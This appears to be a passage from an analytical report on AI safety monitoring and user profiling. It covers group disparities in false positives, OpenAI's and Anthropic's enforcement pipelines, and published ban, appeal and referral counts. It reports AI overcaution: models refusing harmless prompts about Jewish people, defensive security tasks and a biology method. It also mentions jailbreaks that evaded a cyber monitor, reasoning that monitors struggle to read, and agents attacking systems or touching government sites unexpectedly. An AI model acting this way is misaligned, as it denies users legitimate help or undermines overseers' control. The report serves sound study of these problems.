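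Caution meant to prevent harmful text can also restrict harmless discussion. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models and found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless prompts mentioning Jewish people. Protection was weaker for people with disabilities. One model, Airavata, produced harmful text in response to 9% of the toxic prompts about mental disability.

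Neither study shows how a chatbot would treat a Jewish user who asked about something else. But people often write about themselves, so how a chatbot treats messages about a group can affect how it treats members of that group. One of the harmless messages a Llama model refused came from a person who said they were proud to be Jewish.

Overlap also complicates the choice of test. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a model called GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. The excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points when the comparison used identically worded sentences. Eight of GLM's 13 false positives contained slurs that Black speakers had reclaimed for use among themselves, which have no equivalent for most other groups. Holding the wording fixed is the right way to isolate a model's reaction to a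 group's name, but it understates the burden on people who write such sentences, since they don't all use the same wording.

### Small differences across many signals

Account-level aggregation can turn a modest difference between groups into a large one. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses census data to simulate a screening system that raises an alert when a person matches enough attributes. Asian-Pacific Islander men matched 3.68 attributes on average, and Black women matched 1.49.

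| Matches required | False alerts, Asian-Pacific Islander men | False alerts, Black women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.6% | 16.9% | 4 |
| 5 | 34.3% | 2.2% | 16 |
| 7 | 7.7% | 0.1% | 107 |

A stricter threshold helps both groups but leaves one with a larger share of the remaining errors. The same could happen when a company waits for several flags before banning a user, or when *Magnet* requires more of the harmful components on its list. If one group's ordinary conversations trigger slightly more flags, its members may make up nearly all the users who reach the limit by mistake.

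### Whether model monitoring avoids the problem

A model monitor can treat groups unequally without profiling any user, because it may intervene more often in some people's conversations. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, models moved further from their default character after users disclosed emotional vulnerability. Activation capping would therefore tend to change answers to distressed users more often.

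A monitor can intervene more often with one group of users without making more mistakes with that group. In an invented example, a chatbot gives a bad answer in 20% of conversations with distressed users and 2% of other conversations. A monitor corrects 80% of the bad answers and needlessly changes 5% of the good ones in both groups. It would intervene in 20% of the distressed users' conversations and 6.5% of the others, but 80% of its interventions with distressed users would be justified, compared with about 25% of those with everyone else.

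A monitor based on the Assistant Axis would probably have unequal false positive rates across user groups. A model's position on the axis depends heavily on what the user has just written, so a good, warm answer to a grieving person may fall below the minimum when a good answer about a spreadsheet does not. Capping could then make the warm answer needlessly colder. Lu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens to different kinds of users.

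Capping improved the answers to a distressed user in the conversations that Lu and colleagues replayed. If it does so reliably, distressed users would gain the most from the extra interventions, and a mistake would usually mean a worse answer, not a lost account or a visit from the police. This argument depends on the company using the signal only to change the answer. If staff also use it to select people for review, distressed users will come under suspicion more often than others.

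Monitors that use an AI judge may also misread dialects. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested models that detect emotions in text. One model, SpanEmo, wrongly detected emotions in 25% of cases when texts had few features of African American English and in 60% when they had many. The best-performing models detected anger and disgust too often in African American English and joy too rarely. A judge with this fault might lower a chatbot's score for failing to calm a user who was never angry, and a system that profiles users might flag that user as a threat.

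### People whose work resembles misuse

A classifier can wrongly flag security researchers and biologists at a very high rate without much effect on its overall false positive rate. Suppose one user in 1,000 is a security professional, and the classifier wrongly flags 20% of them and 0.05% of everyone else. The overall false positive rate would be only 0.07%, but security professionals would receive nearly 30% of the false flags despite being 0.1% of users.

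*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) examines 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers as refusals. Refusal rates were highest for some of the most useful tasks, at 43.8% for strengthening a system's defences and 34.3% for analysing malware. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

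Telling the models that the work was authorised seemed to make them refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement, and 13.7% of the same requests after the researchers removed it. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate these statements with jailbreaks, since attackers make them too. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, some newer models became less suspicious when the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher, an advantage that a student would not have.

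Biologists report similar trouble with current models. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes asking about a method for removing human DNA from patient samples before analysing the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Claude Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered. One prompt can't establish a refusal rate, but it does show that a refusal can inconvenience a scientist without keeping the information from anyone willing to switch models.

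Even a detailed investigation may not settle whether a flagged scientist is dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic described case studies of biology research that had led it to block accounts. McPhillips (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, that the cases involved working scientists who had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic still could not be certain whether they intended harm. Nobody can calculate a false positive rate for biologists without knowing whether those flagged intended harm.

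Checking the model's answers can still block these professionals, because a correct analysis of malware may contain the same content a classifier is meant to flag. Knowing more about the user could help them, and vetted access relies on this. But InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, relays complaints that verified security specialists can still get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Information about a user can reduce unfair refusals for a verified professional but may increase them for someone whose statement about race is remembered.

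### The missing comparison

No published audit appears to have run both designs on the same users and reported error rates by group. Kim and colleagues tested filters on rewritten prompts, Haq and Saldías tested models' answers, and Lu and colleagues used simulated users. Researchers could compare the designs directly by recruiting volunteers who state their own dialect, first language and occupation, then running a drift monitor and a user-profiling system on the same conversations. Native speakers of each dialect or language could judge the chatbot's answers, and interviews could provide some outside evidence of what users wanted.

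Recall would be much easier to compare across user groups for model monitoring than for user profiling. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that an audit needs about 200 cases per group to detect a 10-point disadvantage when the usual error rate is 10%. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, so about 2,200 guidance conversations per group would include 200 real cases. If one user in a million is planning violence, as in the earlier invented example, finding 200 real cases would take 200 million users per group.

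False positive rates are easier to compare across groups, even for violence. When almost everyone in a group is harmless, the share that gets flagged is nearly the same as the false positive rate, so a company could estimate the rate without establishing anyone's intent. But it would need to know which group each user belonged to. For race, religion or mental health, that means asking users for sensitive information or guessing it from what they write.

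## How AI companies' deployed systems combine the two designs

OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor their models and profile their users, often in the same conversation. Outsiders know these systems mostly from the companies' own descriptions, which explain the steps but seldom give error rates. Other companies' systems may work differently.

### From a flagged chat to a police referral

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he wants to hurt a former colleague, and a week later asks which doors of the colleague's office building stay unlocked. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes what could happen next.

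The first safeguard is ChatGPT itself, which OpenAI trains to refuse to give instructions or planning help that could meaningfully enable violence. OpenAI also uses automated tools to look for signs of danger in what users write and do, including classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known harmful ones. OpenAI says on a help page that its tools scan ChatGPT's answers as well as users' messages and uploads, and that the typical result is a warning or a blocked answer.

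If the tools flag the man, a trained reviewer reads the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any relevant patterns in his past behaviour. The reviewer then dismisses the case, passes it on or bans him. After a ban, OpenAI may also close his other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones.

When a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI staff investigate it more deeply and assess the overall risk using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. The user need not have told ChatGPT the target, means and timing, because OpenAI recognises that people planning violence may leave these out.

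| Stage | Question | What OpenAI judges |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reply | How much can it safely answer? | the request and the answer |
| Automated detection | Is there a sign of danger? | messages, answers and the user's behaviour |
| Human review | Did the user break the rules, and might he act? | the person |
| Deeper investigation | How high is the risk? | the person |
| Referral | Is the risk imminent and credible? | the person |

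In the later stages, which have the most serious consequences, companies judge the person. They can still ban a user for conduct alone, since asking for help with an attack breaks the rules whether or not the user would carry it out. But a referral requires them to predict what the user will do.

None of these stages checks whether ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI's AI judges, which look for faults in the model's answers, might detect that, but the company did not say in April whether its reviewers see the judges' findings.

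The emphasis on users comes from the kinds of harm OpenAI first looked for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that while ChatGPT was drawing some people into delusions, the company's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. They were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress, and a man whom the chatbot was flattering into a delusion had done nothing they were looking for.

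In its April account, OpenAI also doesn't say how many reviewers it has, how quickly they work or how many flags they dismiss. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. Such a backlog would be most dangerous in the rare real cases, because they wait in the same queue as the false positives.

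Users can appeal a ban. OpenAI asks them for account identifiers, any relevant context and, if they suspect someone else used the account, dates and details of unauthorised charges. Bank records can help show that a thief used an account, but a novelist whom a reviewer mistook for someone planning a murder has no comparable record of her intentions.

### Warning signs from earlier chats

The man's question about doors is more worrying when considered alongside his threat from the week before. OpenAI's safety summaries, introduced in May 2026, carry such information from one chat to the next. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI gave the summaries an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT respond too cautiously to a harmless user in later chats. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between answers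 with and without the summaries in everyday chats, but that test may not reveal problems for the few people whose harmless chats resemble threats.

OpenAI announced more changes on October 30, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), which quotes the announcement at length, reports that ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence. ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. The company planned to start introducing the changes within weeks.

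Ending the chat stops the chatbot from reinforcing a user's fixation, whether or not the user is dangerous. It could also cut off someone who was using the chat to calm down. Waiting until several chats have been ended before pausing an account would do little to protect a crime novelist, since work on one manuscript could cause all of those chats to be ended. OpenAI did not define the warning signs or report how many chats it ended or accounts it paused.

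One of the October changes requires no judgement about the user. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. These limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". OpenAI won't have to distinguish historians from people who want to imitate an attack, but historians will also get less detail, even if it is available elsewhere online.

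### Checks on cybersecurity and biology

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes cybersecurity safeguards for a model that powers Codex, the company's coding agent. A fast classifier first checks whether a message or answer concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second model rates how dangerous the content is, on a scale from low-risk techniques to harmful actions such as stealing passwords. The system can then block the content or send the user's traffic to a weaker model.

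Cybersecurity experts labelled a deliberately difficult set of messages and answers to test the second model. It performed differently on the two:

| What the monitor judged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' messages | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

The monitor caught a larger share of dangerous answers than of dangerous messages, but about three-quarters of the answers it flagged were not dangerous enough to block. Its precision may have been lower for answers than for messages only because dangerous answers were rarer in the test, since a model refuses some dangerous requests. OpenAI did not publish the share of dangerous cases, so outsiders can't calculate how often the monitor flagged harmless messages or answers. The company favoured recall over precision, and acknowledged that the many false positives could delay the detection of real attackers.

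Flags also affect the user's account. OpenAI uses strikes to track each account's risk over time. Flagged Codex sessions get further automated analysis and sometimes human review. The company considers the harm the account's activity could do and the user's apparent intent. It may then warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

OpenAI relied partly on this enforcement to deal with people who jailbreak the model. But many of the flags come from the same monitor that a jailbreak may have evaded, so an attacker who evades it might collect few strikes. Testers found six jailbreaks that worked against the monitor on all six test requests, and 132 other cases that it should have blocked. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on 78% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 tries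 at each.

By June 2026, OpenAI had added checks for users of GPT-5.6 in Codex and the API, the interface through which other software uses its models. It planned to extend them to ChatGPT. The content of a single request or answer about cybersecurity or biology can trigger a check, and so can a high volume of recent requests that automated systems flag as risky. In the second case, the checks depend on the account's history and can run on every request. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their systems, might then wait longer for answers to unrelated requests, such as one for a recipe.

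During a check, an automated system examines the answer, then releases or withholds it. Users may be able to avoid the wait by switching to GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model without these checks. The checks on an account end once its recent activity no longer meets the criteria and a temporary period has passed, but new risky requests can extend that period. The penetration tester's job consists of such requests, so the checks might continue for as long as she keeps working.

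OpenAI tells users that a check does not by itself mean they have broken a rule. Giving an answer a thumbs-down does not immediately lift the checks, and someone whose legitimate requests keep failing has to send the support team the exact message, the time and a description of the task. OpenAI also recommends that users ask for a defensive outcome and leave out unnecessary details of how to exploit a weakness, which an attacker can also do.

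The API poses a further problem because many people may use the model through one company's account. The company can attach a code, called a safety identifier, to each request to show which of its users sent it. If it does, OpenAI can cut off one suspicious user after human review and warnings. Otherwise, that user's activity can lead OpenAI to block the whole organisation for seven days, unless support lifts the restriction sooner. The identifiers help protect innocent users from losing access because of someone else's behaviour, but they also let OpenAI track each user's suspicious activity separately.

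Companies with a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not keep their data, can also lose access this way. OpenAI may block their individual requests as well, sometimes partway through an answer.

By November 2026, these API rules covered two specialist models: GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates High for cybersecurity risk, and GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical. The June rules for ordinary accounts apply to GPT-5.6 and may not match OpenAI's practice for newer general models such as GPT-6 Astra.

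### Proving a legitimate purpose

The penetration tester can avoid some of these restrictions by proving who she is. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a developer fixing the code or from someone planning to break into a system. The wording is the same in both cases, so OpenAI looks for evidence about the person.

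When the programme began in February, any logged-in user could use GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber capabilities, but people who often used them for high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep access. By November, the programme had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Daybreak Blue approval covers only a particular person or service, project, model and product. The specialist models require separate approval under Daybreak Red, for which a verified identity is not enough. Users of these models therefore need approval before they start, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex users had to verify their identity only after frequent high-risk use.

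OpenAI continues to monitor approved users, and those who frequently seek help with harmful actions can lose access. The company acknowledges that attackers might get through its vetting or its identity-verification supplier might make a mistake.

An incident at Anthropic shows both the value and the danger of relying on a user's identity. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every human message from the period when the filters were off for harmful biological content. Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

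Knowing where the transcripts came from gave an innocent explanation for 95% of the flags. But staff read only 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic also acknowledged that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its suppliers, for example as a red-teamer. That attacker's transcripts would have appeared to have the same innocent explanation.

### Predicting a user's age

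OpenAI also profiles users by age. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, reported that the company was introducing age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on January 20, 2026, with the EU to follow within weeks. OpenAI considers how long the account has existed, when it is usually active, how the person uses ChatGPT over time, and the age they have given. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would treat users as under 18 when it was unsure of their age. This protects more teenagers but misclassifies more adults.

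Users whom the system classifies as under 18 get a version called ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI began rolling out worldwide on August 18, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that a new prediction can move someone to the teen version even after they have used the adult one. The account stays active, and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

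An adult whose age the system misjudges can correct the mistake by sending a selfie to Persona, a company that verifies identities. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that Persona may ask some users for an official ID, and that many users dislike having to hand over more personal information to correct the system's error. Verification may not be available for every account, since OpenAI tells users to check whether theirs is eligible.

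The October changes make these mistakes more serious. ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems that could be misused, even if they show no sign of violent intent. If the system mistakes a 40-year-old locksmith for a teenager, he could lose help with his work. He can at least prove his age, but an adult suspected of planning violence has no document to prove he isn't. As Bot Mutiny points out, OpenAI's October announcement gave no figures on how many adults the system misclassifies.

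### Monitoring the model in production

OpenAI also runs a monitor that checks whether an AI agent is following its user's instructions. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the company can pause or end a chat with an Astra model if the agent may have misread its instructions, for example when handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. If the chat is paused, the user can read what the monitor found, compare it with what they asked for and, if that option is available, let the agent continue.

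This arrangement makes good use of the user's knowledge of what they wanted. A user normally has no reason to lie about whether the agent should have deleted a folder, whereas in an account-level check OpenAI can't simply trust what a user says about their purpose, because an attacker would lie. A false alarm interrupts the work but doesn't accuse the user of anything.

The monitor has gaps, however. On mobile devices, and for customers with zero data retention, a chat can end without a detailed explanation or any way to resume it. In the API, the monitor covers only requests that use certain features. It runs alongside the agent without checking each action in advance, so the agent may delete the folder before the monitor responds.

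Companies also monitor the agents that their own staff use. In February, OpenAI reported that it monitored all internal use of Codex through its standard software. The company acknowledged that this monitoring could not prevent harm because it did not happen in real time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a detailed appendix on internal monitoring, with sections on later review and on classifiers that block actions.

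Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude assess the safety of its own conversations with users. After each reply, a short instruction prompts Claude to report whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how high a priority the case should be for human review (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). The method takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation.

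The model assesses a conversation it took part in, but the method mainly detects misuse by the user. Claude can flag a harmful request even if it refused to help, though a jailbreak that got Claude to help might also lead it to judge the conversation safe. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so they would not reveal a mistake that both systems made. Even a 1% rate would produce many false flags, but the priority scores let reviewers start with the most urgent cases.

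Other monitors read the model's internal activity. Anthropic's probes for weapons-related requests do this to catch users' misuse, and Google's probes for Gemini have a similar design. Anthropic also uses internal activity to look for misbehaviour by the model itself. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text. The tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

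Anthropic wants such monitors because a model's written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

When Anthropic investigates incidents, such as its models' attacks on real computer systems, it also reads the models' internal activity to work out why they acted as they did. An imperfect tool can be useful in an investigation because researchers have time to check its results against other evidence. There is much less time for this when a monitor has to stop an agent before its next action.

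## Published counts of bans, appeals and police referrals

Anthropic and OpenAI publish some counts of the actions they take against users. Unlike tests, these counts describe real enforcement, but they rarely show how often the companies' decisions were correct. Anthropic's counts are more useful because they include appeals.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

The figures for late 2024 come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), and the later ones come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and that page's January and July 2026 editions. The percentages in the table are calculated from Anthropic's rounded numbers.

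| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

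Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold, while overturned bans grew about 25-fold, so the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%. More mistakes could explain the increase, but so could a more lenient appeals team, or one faulty rule that banned tens of thousands of accounts before Anthropic reversed it. The July edition doesn't give a reason.

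It also doesn't specify whether the 42,000 overturned bans belong to the 398,000 appeals from the same six months. If many of those appeals were still undecided at the end of June, the success rate among decided appeals was higher than 11%.

The reasons for bans may have changed too. In 2025, Anthropic described bans as a response to violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. The January 2026 edition added violations of its terms of service and of its policy on supported regions. Anthropic can therefore correctly ban a harmless user, such as a woman in an unsupported country who translates recipes with Claude. The company doesn't publish how many of the 11.4 million bans were of this kind, so the total can't be read as a count of dangerous users.

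### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Calculating a false positive rate for bans requires the total number of harmless accounts. Suppose Claude had 200 million harmless accounts and Anthropic had banned 1.14 million of them by mistake. The false positive rate would be 0.57%, but a tenth of the 11.4 million bans would be wrong.

Appeals tell us more about that second number, the share of bans that are wrong, but they don't settle it. About 96% of the banned accounts in early 2026 led to no appeal. Let *a* be the share of wrongly banned users who appeal and *s* the share of their appeals that succeed. If Anthropic never overturns a correct ban, then

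wrong bans = overturned bans / (*a* × *s*)

Anthropic publishes only the overturned bans. The table tries two invented sets of values for the rest.

| Assumption | *a* | *s* | Wrong bans, early 2026 | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of wrongly banned users appeal, and most of them win | 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| Few appeal, and half of them lose | 5% | 50% | 1,680,000 | 15% |

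Both rows fit the published counts, although one has sixteen times as many wrong bans as the other.

People who appeal are not a random sample of banned users. Someone who did nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than a fraudster, which would make mistakes more common among appealed bans than among the rest. But a wrongly banned user may instead switch to another chatbot, particularly if they used Claude only occasionally. A low success rate could mean that few of the appealed bans were mistakes, or that the company rejects nearly every appeal without reading it.

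Another problem with the rate per ban is that it counts accounts, not people. If Anthropic banned another five million spam accounts, the share of bans overturned would fall, but honest users would be no safer from a mistaken ban.

### What a random re-review would add

Anthropic could get a much better estimate of how many bans are wrong by re-examining a random sample, whether or not anyone had appealed. Suppose experienced reviewers examined 2,000 bans and found 60 mistakes. The estimated share of wrong bans would be 3%, with a margin of error from about 2.3% to 3.8%. Across 11.4 million bans, that would be roughly 270,000 to 440,000 mistakes. At fifteen minutes per case, the review would take one person about three months.

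The sample would also supply the missing values in the formula. If 12 of the 60 wrongly banned users had appealed, *a* would be about 20%, and the results of those 12 appeals would roughly indicate *s*. Anthropic could mix in accounts it had not banned, without telling reviewers which ones they were, to keep reviewers from simply approving earlier decisions. It could also draw a separate sample for each reason for banning, since an average over all bans might hide a high error rate in a small category such as violence.

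A re-review works best for bans that depend on facts a reviewer can check, such as where the user was. For a ban over violent intent, the new reviewer may repeat the old one's mistake, so the number of errors found would be a minimum. Interviews with some of the sampled users could catch a few more, though people who were planning violence would have reason to lie.

### Codex users moved to a weaker model

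Ban counts leave out milder measures, which can affect many users without producing an appeal. In February 2026, OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards wrongly flagged some people using GPT-5.3-Codex for programming and sent their requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. A bug apparently caused some of the false flags.

Affected users did not always know that OpenAI had rerouted them. In *Ask HN* (2026), a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a paying user described a session that became much slower in the afternoon. He turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had produced an answer on February 12. According to a notice in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, users could verify their identity to regain access, and OpenAI was still planning to add messages telling people that it had rerouted them.

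Complaints continued after February. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan collects April reports from someone reorganising their own program's interface, a competitor in a machine-learning contest and someone working on a video-download tool. He also explains that repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to the weaker model, so a few mistaken flags could affect everything the user asked for.

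None of these accounts includes an estimate from OpenAI of how many people it wrongly flagged. Vaughan counts dozens of reported cases and concludes that false positives were common enough to disrupt everyday programming. The reports show that harmless work set off the classifier, but dozens of complaints could come from a hundred affected users or a hundred thousand, because people who never noticed the change would not have complained.

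OpenAI could measure this better than outsiders can, because its logs record which model produced each answer. It could count the accounts it moved and then have programmers check a random sample of the flagged requests.

### OpenAI's referrals to the police

OpenAI disclosed in a post on October 30 that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the post has no figure for an earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or agency, and no count of how many referrals concerned threats to specific people or led to arrests or charges.

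The number of referrals does limit how high the false positive rate could be. If ChatGPT had a billion users, as in the earlier invented example, 200 referrals would be one for every five million users. Even if every referral were a mistake, the false positive rate for the quarter would be tiny. But precision could still be 5% or 95%, and the count doesn't show how many people planning violence OpenAI missed.

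OpenAI wrote that its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. According to the news report that Rijo summarises, the man spent 54 days in detention. Since his release on August 13, he has had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from the boy. His lawyer says he is not guilty.

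Based on those dates, his detention began around June 20. OpenAI must therefore have referred him before the third quarter began, so his case is probably not among the 200, though it may still be a good example of what a referral can achieve.

The lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not tell from this evidence whether the chatbot had discouraged him, played along with what it took for fiction, or encouraged him.

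A useful report on outcomes would say how many referred people the police identified, judged dangerous, charged, directed to help or cleared. Arrests alone would be a poor measure, because a correct referral may lead to no arrest or charge if the person gives up his plan after an officer visits, and police can arrest someone who never meant what he wrote. To estimate recall, OpenAI would also have to count attacks by users it had not referred.

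OpenAI already publishes the outcomes of police requests for user data. In its report on government requests for the second half of 2025, OpenAI lists 309 requests for user data and says it disclosed data in response to 209. Only one of the 10 emergency requests led to a disclosure. OpenAI publishes only the total for the referrals it makes to the police itself.

OpenAI may publish more figures in early 2027, when it plans to release the first edition of its Community Safety Report, covering July to December 2026. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data" on how well its safeguards work but, as Rijo notes, it hasn't committed to any particular metric.

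### Child-abuse reports

Far more data exists on reports of child sexual abuse material. Online platforms send these to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that passes them to the police in many countries. Anthropic sent 15,079 in the first half of 2026:

| Basis for the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The file matched a known one | 12,614 | 84% |
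| A classifier identified new material | 2,018 | 13% |
| Grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child | 193 | 1% |

These categories leave 254 reports unexplained.

Matching known files is much easier than classifying new ones. A match links an upload to a file that somebody has already examined, so the main risks are a wrong database entry or a mistake about who uploaded the file. A classifier has to judge a picture that nobody has checked, and might misread a photo that a parent took to show a doctor. In both cases the company is assessing a file rather than a person's intentions. The 193 other reports are closer to OpenAI's violence referrals, because they can depend on what an adult intends towards a child. Anthropic doesn't publish how often the police confirmed each type of report.

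Anthropic's totals are hard to compare over time. It reported 421 pieces of content in late 2024, 613 in early 2025 and 5,005 in late 2025, by which time it had begun using classifiers as well as matching known files. Its figure for early 2026, 15,079, counts reports instead of pieces of content. Better detection and the change of unit could account for much of the increase.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, more than eight times Anthropic's number. Both totals count reports rather than suspects. OpenAI explains in an earlier publication on child safety that it may send several reports about the same user or file, and that supplements to earlier reports also count.

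Police forces have published the outcomes of reports from platforms in general. Germany's federal police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353 (52%) were relevant under German criminal law, according to the interior ministry's press release *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2025). In June 2026, *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) still put the share at slightly more than half.

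German police may set a report aside even though the platform identified the picture correctly, because a picture can break a platform's rules, or another country's law, without being a crime in Germany. So the member of the German parliament whom Meister quotes goes too far in calling the rest of the reports false.

heise online's *Sexual abuse* adds that the federal police forwarded cases to state authorities about 16,000 times from the 2024 reports. That is 8% of the number of reports, but it isn't a success rate, because one case can combine several reports and some uploads can't be traced to a person.

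Irish figures show how much depends on the category chosen. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, or ICCL, obtained a breakdown of more than 4,000 reports that the Irish police received in 2020:

| Police category | Reports | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse material | 852 | 20% |
| Not child abuse material | 471 | 11% |
| Below the threshold | 606 | 14% |
| Age undetermined | 506 | 12% |
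| IP address that the police could not follow up | 940 | 22% |
| "Actionable" | 409 | 10% |

The list leaves out several smaller categories. Critics and defenders can both cite these figures, since only a tenth of the reports were actionable and only 11% were definitely innocent. Of the reports that the police marked as either abuse material or not, 64% were abuse material. ICCL thinks the true number of false positives is higher than 471, because the police had not explained terms such as "below the threshold". Its director, Liam Herrick, told the broadcaster RTÉ that the police also seemed to keep the information from innocent reports, so a mistake might remain on file after an officer had recognised it.

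These percentages don't carry over directly to referrals about violence. Judging intent is harder than judging a file, which suggests lower precision, but OpenAI's staff investigate before making a referral, whereas platforms send many child-abuse reports automatically. The German and Irish data are more useful as a model for follow-up. The police had to sort the reports anyway, and publishing the totals required no details about any suspect.

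### The missing counts for model monitoring

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish regular counts of what its model monitors find. Anthropic writes in the overview of its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that it monitors Claude's behaviour after release and uses the results to improve safety, but the overview doesn't include the number of faults found.

The nearest substitutes are test results and descriptions of single incidents. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o. The comparison, which covered 630 answers, shows which model did better but not how many users got a bad answer. Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) covers a September disclosure that OpenAI's agents had interacted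 with several US government websites in unexpected ways. Disclosures like this can reveal serious faults, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents performed.

Counts for model monitoring could follow the same pattern as counts of bans:

| For bans | For model monitoring |
|---|---|
| Accounts banned | Conversations with an alarm, and the number checked |
| Appeals | Users' complaints about bad or dangerous answers |
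| Bans overturned | Alarms that reviewers dismissed |
| Random re-review of bans | Random review of alarms and of conversations without one |

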